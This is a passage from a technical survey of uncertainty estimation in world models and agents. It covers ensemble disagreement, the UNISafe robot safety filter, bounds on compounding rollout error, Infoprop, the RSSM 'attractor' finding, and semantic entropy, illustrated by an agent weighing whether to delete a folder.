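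For an agent that can do permanent damage, halting seems better than a penalty, because a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty. An agent with a penalty might go ahead with a deletion whose effects are very uncertain if it expected to free 500 GB. Yu and colleagues regard this as a possible advantage, since the agent may take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. That is reasonable for a simulated robot, which can fall over without being damaged.

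*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that penalties based on ensemble disagreement were good at identifying wrong predictions and less accurate at identifying situations far from the training data. These situations don't always produce wrong predictions, because a model sometimes predicts well far from its data. For an agent about to act, detecting errors is more useful than detecting unfamiliar situations.

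### What newer systems do with the score

Recent work mostly uses disagreement to decide which imagined experience an agent should learn from. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends a rollout as soon as it enters an unreliable region. This is mathematically a MOReL-style halt, except that the final state gives a reward of zero instead of a large penalty.

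Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues (2026), in *WIMLE*, keep every imagined step and give it a weight:

$$w(s,a) = \frac{1}{\sigma(s,a)+1}$$

Each of several world models generates several possible next states, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation across all of them. When the agent learns from these predictions, a step on which all samples agree gets a weight of 1, a step with $\sigma = 1$ gets 0.5, and one with $\sigma = 9$ gets 0.1. The agent also learns from real experience, which always gets a weight of 1. With this method, a simulated humanoid solved 8 of 14 tasks, while two strong methods without a world model solved 4 and 5.

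WIMLE deliberately combines uncertainty from ignorance and from chance in $\sigma$, since both make an imagined step noisy to learn from. Aghabozorgi and colleagues prove that positive weights do not change the values that learning converges to. This result is reassuring if the imagined steps are noisy but right on average. If they are systematically wrong and no real experience covers the same situation, the agent will still learn the wrong value, though more slowly.

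*Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement in two opposite ways. While exploring, the agent is rewarded for high disagreement, so it collects data where its model is weak. When it learns from imagined rollouts, it discards those with high disagreement. An agent on someone's computer could safely explore this way only in a disposable copy of the system.

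All three systems apply the score during training. None is described as using it to stop a trained agent just before a bad action, which is what matters for the cleanup command.

### A filter that acts on disagreement

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents the most complete example of such a check, a safety filter for robots called UNISafe. The filter sits between the robot and its controller, such as a learned policy or a person with a joystick, and replaces actions that look dangerous.

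In one UNISafe demonstration, a world model predicts camera images of a small simulated car driving into a forbidden zone. The training data never showed a car there, and in the predicted images the car suddenly jumps to a safe place. The final image looks ordinary, so a check on the predicted state alone would miss the error. UNISafe therefore scores the whole transition, meaning the latent state together with the action.

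Making several copies of a large world model is expensive and can make training unstable. Seo and colleagues instead freeze one world model and train 5 or 10 small networks to predict its next latent state. Each outputs a normal distribution $\hat f_k$, and the score is the *Jensen-Rényi divergence* of the $K$ distributions:

$$u = H_2\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \hat f_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H_2(\hat f_k), \qquad H_2(p) = -\log \int p(z)^2\,dz$$

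This has the same form as mutual information, total uncertainty minus average uncertainty, but with a different entropy that is easy to compute for mixtures of normal distributions. For two networks whose means lie a distance $d$ apart and which both report a standard deviation $s$, it works out to

$$u = -\ln\frac{1+e^{-d^2/4s^2}}{2}$$

Suppose two networks' mean predictions of where a block will end up differ by 1 cm. If each network predicts 1 cm of random variation, $u$ is 0.12. If each predicts only 0.1 cm, $u$ is 0.69, the most that two networks with equal noise can reach. The variance of the two means is the same in both cases, so a score based on it would not distinguish them.

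Next the filter needs a threshold $\epsilon$ above which a transition counts as unfamiliar. Seo and colleagues set it by conformal prediction, from recorded runs that they had kept out of training. In a block-handling task they used 100 such runs. For each run they found the score that 95% of its steps stay below, sorted the 100 results and took the 96th smallest. For a new run of the same kind,

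$$P\big(\text{at least 95\% of its steps have } u \le \epsilon\big) \ge 0.95$$

Because all the calibration runs are familiar ones, the guarantee limits false alarms but not how often the filter misses an unfamiliar transition. It would still hold if $u$ were a random number unrelated to the situation, and the filter would then flag disastrous steps just as rarely as harmless ones. Any improvement on that depends on the quality of the disagreement score, which only experiments can measure.

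The two kinds of mistake also trade off. Seo and colleagues considered a stricter rule that required all steps of a familiar run, not just 95%, to stay below the threshold. This raised the threshold, so the filter classified too many unfamiliar transitions as familiar.

Flagging a transition is of little use if the robot is already bound to fail, so the filter looks ahead. It combines a learned failure detector $\ell_z$, which is positive for safe states, with the uncertainty score, and computes a safety value $V$ from imagined futures:

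$$\ell(z,u) = \min\{\ell_z(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\}, \qquad V(z,u) = \min\big\{\ell(z,u),\ \max_a V(z',u')\big\}$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant and $z', u'$ are the predicted next state and score. $V$ is negative if even the best available actions lead to a known failure or into unfamiliar territory. Before each action the filter checks whether $u$ exceeds $\epsilon$ or the next state's $V$ is too low, and if so it substitutes the action that keeps $V$ highest. In an extended version the robot stops and waits for a person if the substitute is itself too uncertain.

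### How well the filter worked

The simulated car provides the cleanest test because its true safe and unsafe states can be computed. When the training data contained no failures, UNISafe classified 5% of the unsafe states as safe at its calibrated threshold, and 56% after Seo and colleagues raised the threshold by 0.3. The calibrated threshold was good, but they could only know this because they knew which states were unsafe, which an agent in a new environment won't know.

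In a second version, the data contained 1,000 expert runs and 50 random ones, of which a few ended in failure. UNISafe misclassified 5% of unsafe states as safe, while an otherwise similar filter without the uncertainty score misclassified 30%. From 181 difficult starting positions, UNISafe kept the car safe 82% of the time, and the other filter did so 63% of the time. The two filters were equally accurate when the data included 500 or more random runs, as expected if disagreement makes up for missing examples of failure.

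The next task was harder. A simulated arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one, from 1,000 random starting positions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe, largest reported standard deviation | 64% | 25% | 11% |
| UNISafe, variance of the means | 54% | 18% | 28% |
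| UNISafe, Jensen-Rényi divergence | 72% | 20% | 8% |

Filtering by the plain variance of the means led to slightly fewer failures than filtering by the Jensen-Rényi divergence, but only because it interfered with about half of all actions, which often kept the arm from finishing. Separating ignorance from chance therefore made the filter less obstructive, but this test doesn't show that it made the robot safer. MOPO's practical score, the largest reported standard deviation, was the weakest of the three. Even with the best filter, the arm failed one time in five.

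Seo and colleagues also trained a policy on the same task with a MOPO-style penalty based on the same divergence. It failed 63% of the time. Adding the UNISafe filter reduced failures to 26%, but a third of the attempts then ran out of time. An agent that can do harm seems to need a separate check before it acts, even if its training already discouraged uncertain actions.

Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a real robot arm that pulled one block from a Jenga tower and placed it on top. They trained on 720 runs, 90 of them failures, and used 30 more to set the threshold. They then replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had each toppled the tower. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with the filter for known failures only. UNISafe intervened at a safety value of 0.05 and the other filter at 0.2, but the higher value makes that filter intervene earlier, so the difference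 shouldn't favor UNISafe.

The effect is large, but the sample was small and favourable. Every sequence was already known to end badly, so the replays can't show how often the filter would spoil a good move. The block layout was also the same throughout, and the filter performs worse when the dynamics change.

### Which errors cause disagreement

Disagreement over a single step is suited to detecting only one of the four ways a prediction can fail, too little training data. If an agent runs an obscure cleanup tool that appears in almost none of the records, five networks will probably predict five different results, and the agent has good reason to stop. UNISafe's best results also come from cases with too little training data.

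Chance should not make well-trained networks disagree. The risk that another program saves a document into `scratch` just before the deletion shows up, if at all, in the variances they predict. UNISafe plans for what happens on average and doesn't use those variances to guard against unlucky outcomes.

Disagreement among the networks mostly fails to reveal systematic errors, because they all learn from the same incomplete records. Seo and colleagues warn that a prediction can be wrong even when the transition counts as familiar. Their method also measures disagreement among small networks, which only indirectly indicates the reliability of the large model that makes the predictions.

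Disagreement among the networks does not detect a change in the rules if their input stays the same. If neither the description of `scratch` nor the command has changed since last week, the networks return the same predictions as last week, with the same low disagreement score.

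## How error and uncertainty build up over many steps

Disagreement among several networks measures uncertainty about one predicted step at a time, but most plans have more than one step. To clean up a disk, an agent might copy some results elsewhere, delete `scratch`, create it again and restart the program that writes there. In a rollout of this plan, a mistake in the first prediction can make all the later ones wrong.

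### A bound on compounding error

Let $s_t$ be the true state after $t$ steps, $\hat s_t$ the predicted one, and $E_t = \lVert \hat s_t - s_t\rVert$ the distance between them. For a fixed sequence of actions, write $f$ for what the environment does in one step and $\hat f$ for what the model predicts. Adding and subtracting $f(\hat s_t)$ gives

$$E_{t+1} = \lVert \hat f(\hat s_t) - f(s_t)\rVert \le \lVert \hat f(\hat s_t) - f(\hat s_t)\rVert + \lVert f(\hat s_t) - f(s_t)\rVert$$

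The first term on the right is the fresh error the model makes in this step. Call its maximum $e$. The second term is the old error after the environment has acted on it. If the environment moves two nearby states at most $L$ times as far apart in a step, this term is at most $L E_t$. So $E_{t+1} \le e + L E_t$, and since the rollout starts from the true state ($E_0 = 0$),

$$E_H \le e\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{H-1}) = e\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

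For $L = 1$ the sum is just $eH$. With a one-step error of 0.01 and 20 steps, the amplification $L$ matters enormously:

| $L$ | Example | Bound after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | a marble settling at the bottom of a bowl | 0.05 |
| 1 | a block pushed across a table | 0.20 |
| 1.2 | a pole balanced on its end | 1.87 |

Wang (2026), in *Certified World Models*, finds the same three cases for a related quantity, the change in a model's error when a symmetry such as a rotation transforms the situation. The accumulated change levels off at a small nonzero value where the dynamics contract, grows linearly where they are neutral, and grows exponentially where they expand.

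Exponential error growth limits how much further ahead an agent can look with a better model. Suppose the agent can tolerate an error of 0.2. At $L = 1$ it can look 20 steps ahead, and a model with a tenth of the one-step error extends this to 200 steps. At $L = 1.2$ it can look 8 steps ahead, and the same improvement extends this only to 20.

Looking at the real state resets the error to zero. An agent that does this every five steps keeps the bound below 0.075 even at $L = 1.2$, so it can use an estimate of how fast errors grow to decide when to look. Wang tested this on a 40-variable toy model of the atmosphere with a fixed budget of observations. When a network built to respect the system's symmetry set the schedule, the forecast exceeded its error tolerance 10% of the time (the median over runs). An ordinary network overestimated the growth of errors about threefold and used up the observations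 too fast, and the same forecaster exceeded its tolerance 63% of the time. This is a small-scale result from a single-author preprint. Looking again can't undo an irreversible action, so the agent still needs a good prediction up to the first one.

The bound has two weaknesses. First, it assumes the worst case, in which every fresh error pushes in the same direction. If the errors are random, independent and zero on average, their typical total at $L = 1$ grows with the square root of the number of steps, which gives about 0.045 after 20 steps instead of 0.2. Second, $e$ has to bound the one-step error at the *predicted* states. People usually measure this error on recorded data, and a rollout that has drifted away from those data can have a much larger error per step. If the error is split the other way round, $e$ only has to hold at real states, but $L$ then measures how much the learned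 model amplifies errors, instead of how much the environment does.

### Fifty steps at 98%

The distance between predicted and actual states is a poor measure of error for a file system, where a command either deletes a file or doesn't. For plans made of such commands, the probability that every predicted step is right is more useful. If each step is right 98% of the time and the steps are independent, the probability that all fifty steps in a plan are right is $0.98^{50} \approx 36\%$.

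The independence assumption does a lot of work here. The correct formula is

$$P(\text{all right}) = \prod_{t=1}^{50} P(\text{step } t \text{ right} \mid \text{all earlier steps right})$$

Without further assumptions, a per-step accuracy of 98% is compatible with anything from 0% to 98% accuracy for whole 50-step plans. Suppose each plan runs on a single machine, and one machine in fifty runs a synchronization service that the world model doesn't account for. If every prediction is wrong on that machine and right on all the others, accuracy is 98% both per step and for whole plans, assuming plans are spread evenly across the machines. If instead each plan contains exactly one wrong prediction, per-step accuracy is still 98%, but no plan is predicted correctly from beginning to end.

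Real errors probably cluster, because omissions like those in the ServiceNow tests recur from step to step. The share of fifty-step plans that are entirely right is therefore likely to be higher than 36%, but the plans that fail will then contain many wrong steps. The 98% also applies only to predictions that start from a correct state. After an early mistake, like the missing folder in the Gemini CLI incident, later predictions start from an incorrect one.

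An error bound for a whole plan therefore needs evidence about whole plans, as when conformal prediction calibrates a region for a complete trajectory.

### Following many particles

Ensembles offer a way to carry uncertainty forward through a rollout. PETS, the planner by Chua and colleagues, simulates many copies of the current situation, called particles:

1. Copy the current state, say, 20 times.
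2. Give each copy one of the five networks in the ensemble.
3. For each copy, draw the next state at random from the distribution that its network predicts.
4. Repeat from the new states until the end of the plan, then average the predicted rewards over all copies.

The particles spread out as the rollout goes on, partly because of the random draws and partly because the networks disagree. Chua and colleagues describe two variants. In TS1, each particle gets a randomly chosen network at every step, while in TS∞ it keeps the same network throughout.

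The choice between them strongly affects the spread. Suppose half the networks predict that a block slides 1 mm to the left in each step, and the other half predict that it slides 1 mm to the right. After 25 steps under TS∞, the particles are 25 mm to either side of the start. Under TS1, each particle moves back and forth, and the standard deviation is only 5 mm. The environment presumably follows the same rules at step 25 as at step 1, so a network that is right about the block now should be right about it later. TS∞ is consistent with this because it keeps each particle with one network. It also lets the agent group the particles by network and use the law of total variance to separate the spread at the end of a rollout into the part due to ignorance and the part due to chance.

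PETS ranks plans by their average reward, so it makes only limited use of this information about uncertainty. If 19 particles end with a reward of 1 and one ends with −10, the average is 0.45, and PETS ranks this plan above a safe one that averages 0.4. An agent that must avoid permanent damage could rank plans by their worst particles instead.

Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) raise a different criticism of the method in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Switching between networks adds randomness that the real environment doesn't have, and each prediction starts from the previous one, so the extra randomness accumulates. In their toy example, the particles soon cover a much wider range than real trajectories do. A spread that is too wide can at least serve as a warning to an agent deciding whether to act. But many systems use rollouts as training data, and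 an agent trained on rollouts much more random than the real environment can learn the wrong behavior.

### Short branches from real states

The simplest remedy is to keep rollouts short. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) introduces Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), which starts each rollout from a state the agent has visited and uses the model to predict only $k$ steps ahead. Because these starting states come from all along the agent's past trajectories, the rollouts can cover late stages of a task without the model having to predict all the way from the start.

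The price is that the starting states come from the agent's old behavior. *Bidirectional Model-based Policy Optimization* (2020) includes a bound on the gap between a policy's true total reward and its total reward under branched rollouts. If the branches run only forwards, the terms of the bound combine to

$$\frac{2\,r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left[\frac{\gamma^k\,\varepsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma} + k\,\varepsilon_m\right]$$

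Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $\gamma$ is the weight on a reward one step later, $\varepsilon_m$ is the model's one-step error, and $\varepsilon_\pi$ measures how much the agent's policy has changed since it collected the data. Longer branches shrink the first term and increase the second. Adding a step to a branch lowers the bound if $\gamma^k \varepsilon_\pi > \varepsilon_m$.

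With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon_\pi = 0.1$, the best rollout length is 69 steps if the model's error is 0.05, 23 steps if it is 0.08, and zero if it is 0.1 or more. So using the model helps only if its error is smaller than the change in the policy, $\varepsilon_\pi$. The bound's value is too large to be informative, though. In the 69-step case it is about $1{,}690\,r_{\max}$, but two policies' total rewards can differ by at most $200\,r_{\max}$.

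Short branches can also make an agent short-sighted. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that they greatly reduce the error in predicted total reward. In its example of the drawback, the agent gives no weight to anything after the starting state, so the best policy for the branches ignores the future and takes the same greedy action everywhere. In the cleanup case, deleting `scratch` might look harmless for the next five steps but break an analysis that runs at midnight. A short rollout would miss this because it avoids the model's errors about later events only by not predicting those events.

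A fixed rollout length is also the same in easy and hard situations. MACURA, from *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024), builds on MBPO but adjusts the length according to how reliable the model seems. It still caps rollouts at 10 steps in the comparison by Frauenknecht and colleagues. An ensemble's score for the current step also doesn't measure the error accumulated over earlier steps.

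### Stopping when too much information is lost

Frauenknecht and colleagues' own method, Infoprop, keeps a running total. It treats a rollout as a message sent over a noisy line, with the networks' disagreement as the noise. At each step, it works as follows.

1. Combine the ensemble's predictions into one estimate of what the environment would do. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance due to chance in this estimate.
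2. Compute the variance of the networks' means, $\sigma_\Delta^2$, as a measure of ignorance.
3. Draw a next state from one random network, as PETS does.
4. Work out how precisely this draw reveals where the real system would have gone. For a single quantity, the variance that remains is
$$v = \frac{\sigma^2\,\sigma_\Delta^2}{\sigma^2 + \sigma_\Delta^2}$$
5. Record the entropy of what remains as the *information loss* of the step, and continue from a state drawn from that remaining distribution.

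If the networks agree, $\sigma_\Delta = 0$ and no information is lost. If chance and disagreement both have a standard deviation of 1 cm, half the variance remains. Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the imagined states then follow the estimated distribution of the environment, without the added randomness of PETS. They also prove that the information lost along a rollout adds up to the total uncertainty about the matching real trajectory.

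Infoprop stops a rollout when the loss on a single step exceeds the 99th percentile of losses on real recorded data, or when the total loss exceeds 100 times the 1st percentile. Suppose the best-predicted 1% of recorded steps each lose at most 0.02 bits. The limit for the whole rollout is then 2 bits, so a rollout that loses 0.1 bits per step ends after about 20 steps. The method computes both limits separately for each number in the state, and exceeding any one of them ends the rollout.

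On a simulated one-legged hopping robot, Infoprop's rollouts ran for up to 100 steps and stayed close to the real data, while MBPO's had spread widely after 11. Agents trained on Infoprop's rollouts did as well as MACURA's or better on several standard tasks, but learning became unstable on a simulated humanoid. Frauenknecht and colleagues attribute this instability mostly to how the agent learns from the rollouts rather than to the rollouts themselves.

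Infoprop assumes that the ensemble is unbiased wherever the method uses it, so that the networks' errors cancel in the average. A forgotten background service breaks this assumption. The assumption also has an odd effect when the networks predict almost no randomness. The remaining variance $v$ can never exceed $\sigma^2$, so the measured loss stays small however much the networks disagree. That makes sense if their average is right. But file deletions are nearly deterministic, so the method would discard the networks' disagreement, which is the best warning the ensemble can give.

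### Discounting the distant future

Instead of ending a rollout, a planner can give less weight to its later parts. Du, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ELVIS*, use this approach for robots that plan from camera images, where planners often look only three to five steps ahead because the errors grow so quickly. ELVIS imagines a fixed number of steps and computes the value of a plan backwards from the end:

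$$G_t = \hat r_t + \gamma\big[(1-\lambda_t)\,\mu_{t+1} + \lambda_t\,G_{t+1}\big]$$

Here $\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward and $\mu_{t+1}$ is the average estimate of the reward that would follow, taken over an ensemble of value networks. At $\lambda_t = 1$ the planner relies on the rest of the rollout, and at $\lambda_t = 0$ it uses the networks' estimate instead. Du and colleagues report better results than two leading methods on fourteen simulated tasks, and the system also worked on a real sand-spraying robot with a partly blocked view.

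The rule for choosing $\lambda_t$ is questionable as a safeguard. ELVIS lowers $\lambda_t$ when $\mu_t + \beta\sigma_t$ is high, where $\mu_t$ is the predicted value, $\sigma_t$ is the value networks' disagreement, and $\beta$ is a constant. The score includes the predicted value because Du and colleagues also want the robot to explore promising places. As a result, a state that looks bad and very uncertain can get the same score as one that looks fairly good and certain.

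*Learning to Be Uncertain* trains a model, HAUWM, on videos with no record of the actions taken. An ensemble predicts frames at randomly chosen distances into the future, and the training loss encourages the predicted variance, which represents uncertainty, to increase with the distance. After further training for control, the model outperformed earlier methods on three collections of robot tasks.

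Good control performance doesn't show that the variance identifies wrong predictions. A score that only counts the steps into the future also grows with the horizon. On a mixture of near and distant predictions, its AUROC would be well above 0.5, since distant predictions are wrong more often. But all predictions ten steps ahead would get the same score, so the AUROC among them would be exactly 0.5. An agent that compares several ten-step plans needs a score that can differ between them. Uncertainty also shouldn't always grow with the horizon, since the marble in the bowl is easier to locate after a minute than after a second.

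### Rollouts that drift back to the familiar

All the stopping rules above rely on the score rising when a rollout goes wrong. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) found that the score doesn't do this in the recurrent state space model (RSSM), the latent world model behind Dreamer, a widely used family of agents that learn from simulated rollouts.

They used four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a hopper and a two-legged walker move. They trained the system five times on each task, with different random seeds and a million steps per run, and repeated everything with a second version of the RSSM. Five additional networks learned to predict the next latent state, and their disagreement served as the uncertainty score.

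To compare imagined rollouts with real ones, they trained a decoder that reads the positions of the robot's body parts from the latent state, and checked that adding it hardly affected the agent's performance. From each training run, they took the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest, and generated ten imagined rollouts of 50 steps from each state. The trained policy chose the actions from the imagined states. They then ran the same actions in the simulator and measured how far the predicted body positions were from the true ones.

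From familiar starts, the error grew over the 50 steps while disagreement stayed low and flat. From unfamiliar starts, disagreement began high, as it should, but quickly fell to the level seen from familiar starts while the error kept growing. An agent that checked disagreement at step 30 would have found nothing unusual in either case.

In rollouts from 1,000 random starting states per training run, the model also consistently predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator. Its reward predictions were accurate when it could correct its latent state with a real observation before each one, so the overestimates came from chaining predictions together.

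Berger and colleagues attribute this to *attractors* in the RSSM, which are regions of latent space that have plenty of training data and that the model's predictions drift towards. The five networks agree in these regions because they were all trained on many such states. These states also tend to be rewarding, because much of the training data came from an agent that was getting good at its task. For example, the model might predict that a walker is striding along when it has fallen over in the simulator.

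The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the failure. It consists of plots in which Berger and colleagues reduced the latent states to two dimensions and drew the predicted movements as arrows, using the best training run for each task. Rollouts from unfamiliar states bent towards the main stream of arrows. In a comparable plot for an ordinary ensemble, which predicts joint positions and speeds directly, a rollout from an unfamiliar state became unstable, with high disagreement between the members' predictions. Berger and colleagues call these plots observations rather than definitive findings.

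Part of the fall in disagreement may also be due to how the unfamiliar starts were selected. They were chosen because their disagreement was the highest, and extreme scores tend to be followed by less extreme ones whatever the model does. This can't explain the more worrying result, that error grew from familiar starts without any rise in the score. The decoder is also imperfect, though rollouts from familiar starts stayed accurate through the same decoder when the model received real observations.

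The finding matters for UNISafe, a robot safety filter that Berger and colleagues list among the systems that depend on the assumption they tested. UNISafe's imagined car suddenly jumped to a safe place, which looks a lot like the effect of an attractor, and the filter caught the jump because it scored the jump itself. A planner should therefore keep track of the highest score along a rollout, not just the latest one. That would help with unfamiliar starts, but nothing computed from these scores would reveal the slow growth of error from familiar ones. Berger and colleagues suspect that fixing this requires changing how such models represent the world, and that better uncertainty estimates alone won't be enough.

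### Adding up uncertainty over an agent's turns

A language-model agent works in turns. It writes a message or calls a tool, receives a reply, and goes on from there. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, describe the uncertainty of such a run with the chain rule for entropy, by which the uncertainty of a whole sequence is the sum of the uncertainty of each part given the parts before it:

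$$U(\text{run}) = U(E_0,O_0) + \sum_{i=1}^{T}\big[\,U(A_i\mid E_{i-1},O_{i-1}) + U(O_i\mid A_i,E_i)\,\big]$$

$A_i$ is the agent's action in turn $i$, $O_i$ is the resulting observation, and $E_i$ is the state of the environment, including the record of the conversation. $E_0$ and $O_0$ are the task and the user's first request. Each term in this sum is conditional on what came before, so the sum doesn't require the steps to be independent, unlike the product of fifty 98% steps.

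In the brackets, $U(A_i \mid \cdot)$ is uncertainty about what the agent will do, and $U(O_i \mid \cdot)$ is uncertainty about what will happen as a result, which is the uncertainty of an outcome prediction. An agent can have little uncertainty about whether to run a cleanup command but very high uncertainty about what the command will delete.

Oh and colleagues' first experiment used only the agent's side. They ran two models on τ²-bench, a test in which an agent handles customer requests while another language model plays the customer. They averaged three simple scores over each run: how improbable the agent's own words were (the negative log-likelihood), how spread out its word probabilities were, and how much confidence it stated. The table gives each score's AUROC for telling failed runs from successful ones:

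| Model and domain | Success rate | Negative log-likelihood | Entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 51% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 52% | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 45% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 97% | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

These results are poor, and in one row two scores are slightly worse than guessing. The telecom figures for Kimi-K2.5 are based on very few failures, because the model failed in only about one run in thirty. The correlation between score and success was statistically significant only for GPT-4.1 on telecom. In the telecom domain, average uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones, so growing confidence did not indicate that a run was going well.

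Simply adding or averaging the uncertainty of each step handles information-gathering badly. Suppose a hasty agent deletes `scratch` at once, with an uncertainty of 0.3. A careful agent lists the files (0.2), asks the user about one of them (0.2) and then deletes the rest (0.05). The careful agent's total is 0.45, so a sum ranks it as less reliable. Its average is 0.15, which correctly ranks it as more reliable, but an agent could also lower its average by adding pointless turns that it is sure about. Oh and colleagues argue that the score should depend on the type of action, so that a useful question reduces the uncertainty of what follows. Such a score is hard to test at present because only four of the 44 agent benchmarks they surveyed assess every turn, so researchers mostly know that a run failed but not where.

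Oh and colleagues also tried to estimate the missing term, $U(O_i\mid A_i,E_i)$, from the probabilities that the agent's model assigned to the customer's messages. These estimates differed markedly from those of the model that wrote the messages. A language model that is good at choosing actions evidently isn't a good world model of the customer by default, and Oh and colleagues suggest using a separate model to estimate this term.

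### Uncertainty inherited from earlier decisions

Summing uncertainty over turns can hide where it comes from. For example, an agent might pick one of two folders at random and then delete it with complete certainty. Judged on its own, the deletion has zero uncertainty, even though nobody could have predicted before the run which folder the agent would delete.

Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, split the uncertainty of a decision $y_t$ on a task $x$ accordingly:

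$$H(y_t\mid x) = \underbrace{H(y_t\mid y_{1:t-1},x)}_{\text{intrinsic}} + \underbrace{I(y_t;\,y_{1:t-1}\mid x)}_{\text{inherited}}$$

For the deletion, the intrinsic part is 0 and the inherited part is 1 bit. Measuring the inherited part exactly would require exploring every path the agent might have taken. UProp instead samples ten complete runs, with ten alternative decisions at every step, and estimates the inherited part from how similar those alternatives are to the decision the agent continued with. If all ten alternatives at step 1 were nearly the same, step 2 inherits little uncertainty.

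Duan and colleagues tested UProp with five language models on tasks in a Linux operating system, such as finding a file. It predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.75 for the best of seven simpler scores averaged over the steps. On questions that required several Wikipedia searches, it scored 0.63, compared with 0.59. Removing the inherited part from UProp lowered its AUROC on the Linux tasks by 4 to 7 points, but this drop exaggerates the benefit of that part, because UProp without it did worse than the best simple average. The models, which included GPT-4.1-Nano and GPT-3.5-Turbo, were also weak by 2026 standards. Oh and colleagues later tested simple scores on a newer model, and their results give no reason to expect that the problem has become easier.

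After the first few steps, most of the estimated uncertainty was carried over from earlier steps. This fits the view that an agent's steps are far from independent. However, the formula accounts for some of this carried-over uncertainty because later steps have more steps before them, and Duan and colleagues had to correct the total for the length of the run.

An earlier method, SAUP (2024), trains a small statistical model to set how much weight each step's uncertainty gets in the total. SAUP needs examples from the same kind of task, labelled with the correct answers. A company that handles thousands of similar refunds and can check them afterwards could collect these examples, but this is less feasible for an agent on an individual user's laptop.

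None of these methods can yet warn the agent before it runs the cleanup command, because they score runs that the agent has already carried out, with real replies from the system. UProp needs ten such runs. Unless every run takes place in a disposable copy, the folder is gone before the score exists. UProp also assumes that the agent's decisions fully determine the environment's replies, so its calculation leaves out uncertainty about outcomes. To use the chain rule before acting, an agent would have to fill in the observation terms from its own imagined rollout, and the scores could then fail in the way that Berger and colleagues found.

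## Disagreement among a language model's sampled predictions

An agent can get several outcome predictions from a single language model, without training an ensemble. The model usually picks each word at random from the likely ones, so an agent that asks ten times what a command will do may get different answers. If the answers contradict one another, at most one version can be right.

Differences in wording complicate the comparison. For example, "Only temporary files will go" and "the command removes nothing but temporary files" express the same prediction. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced *semantic entropy*, which measures how much the samples vary in meaning rather than wording.

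### From samples to a score

1. Ask the model the same question several times, usually ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that neither can be true without the other. A smaller language model trained to recognize entailment makes these judgements. It sees the question too, so "Paris" can match "The capital of France is Paris".
3. Add up the probability $p(c)$ of each group $c$ and compute the entropy over groups:

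$$SE = -\sum_c p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. In an example by Kuhn and colleagues, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats over the three wordings and 0.33 nats over the two meanings.

The original method calculates $p(c)$ from the probabilities the model assigned to its words. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) added a discrete variant in which $p(c)$ is the share of samples in the group. This variant performed about as well, and it also works with models whose word probabilities are unavailable.

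Suppose that seven of ten predictions about the cleanup command say "only temporary files", two say "user logs too" and one says "command fails". The discrete version gives

$$-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.80 \text{ nats}$$

The maximum entropy for ten samples is $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, when all ten differ. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides the entropy by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which is 0.35 in this example. If all ten samples are "only temporary files", the entropy is 0, even if that prediction is wrong.

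A simpler score, *self-consistency*, is the share of samples in the largest group, which is 0.7 here. (The name comes from a method that picks the majority answer among several chains of reasoning.) It ignores how the other samples divide, so a split of 7 and 3 also scores 0.7, although its entropy is only 0.61.

Both scores depend on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly the model favors its most likely words. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results on trivia questions at 0.5, while Farquhar and colleagues sampled at 1. If the cleanup prediction depended on a single word, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 would change them to 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. The expected entropy would fall from 0.80 to 0.35, although the model itself would be the same. A threshold chosen at one temperature therefore may not work at another.

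*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a model with half a billion parameters that chose answer D on a multiple-choice question with almost no uncertainty about the word, yet gave D, A, B, D and C when sampled five times. A word with a probability near 1 should appear in nearly every sample, so the five samples presumably came from different settings.

### Results on question answering

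Kuhn and colleagues tested their method on OPT, a family of language models with up to 30 billion parameters. With the largest model, semantic entropy separated wrong from right answers with an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, a set of questions about a supplied passage. On TriviaQA, ten samples contained 3.9 different meanings on average when the model's answer was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. Counting the meanings alone gave an AUROC of 0.79.

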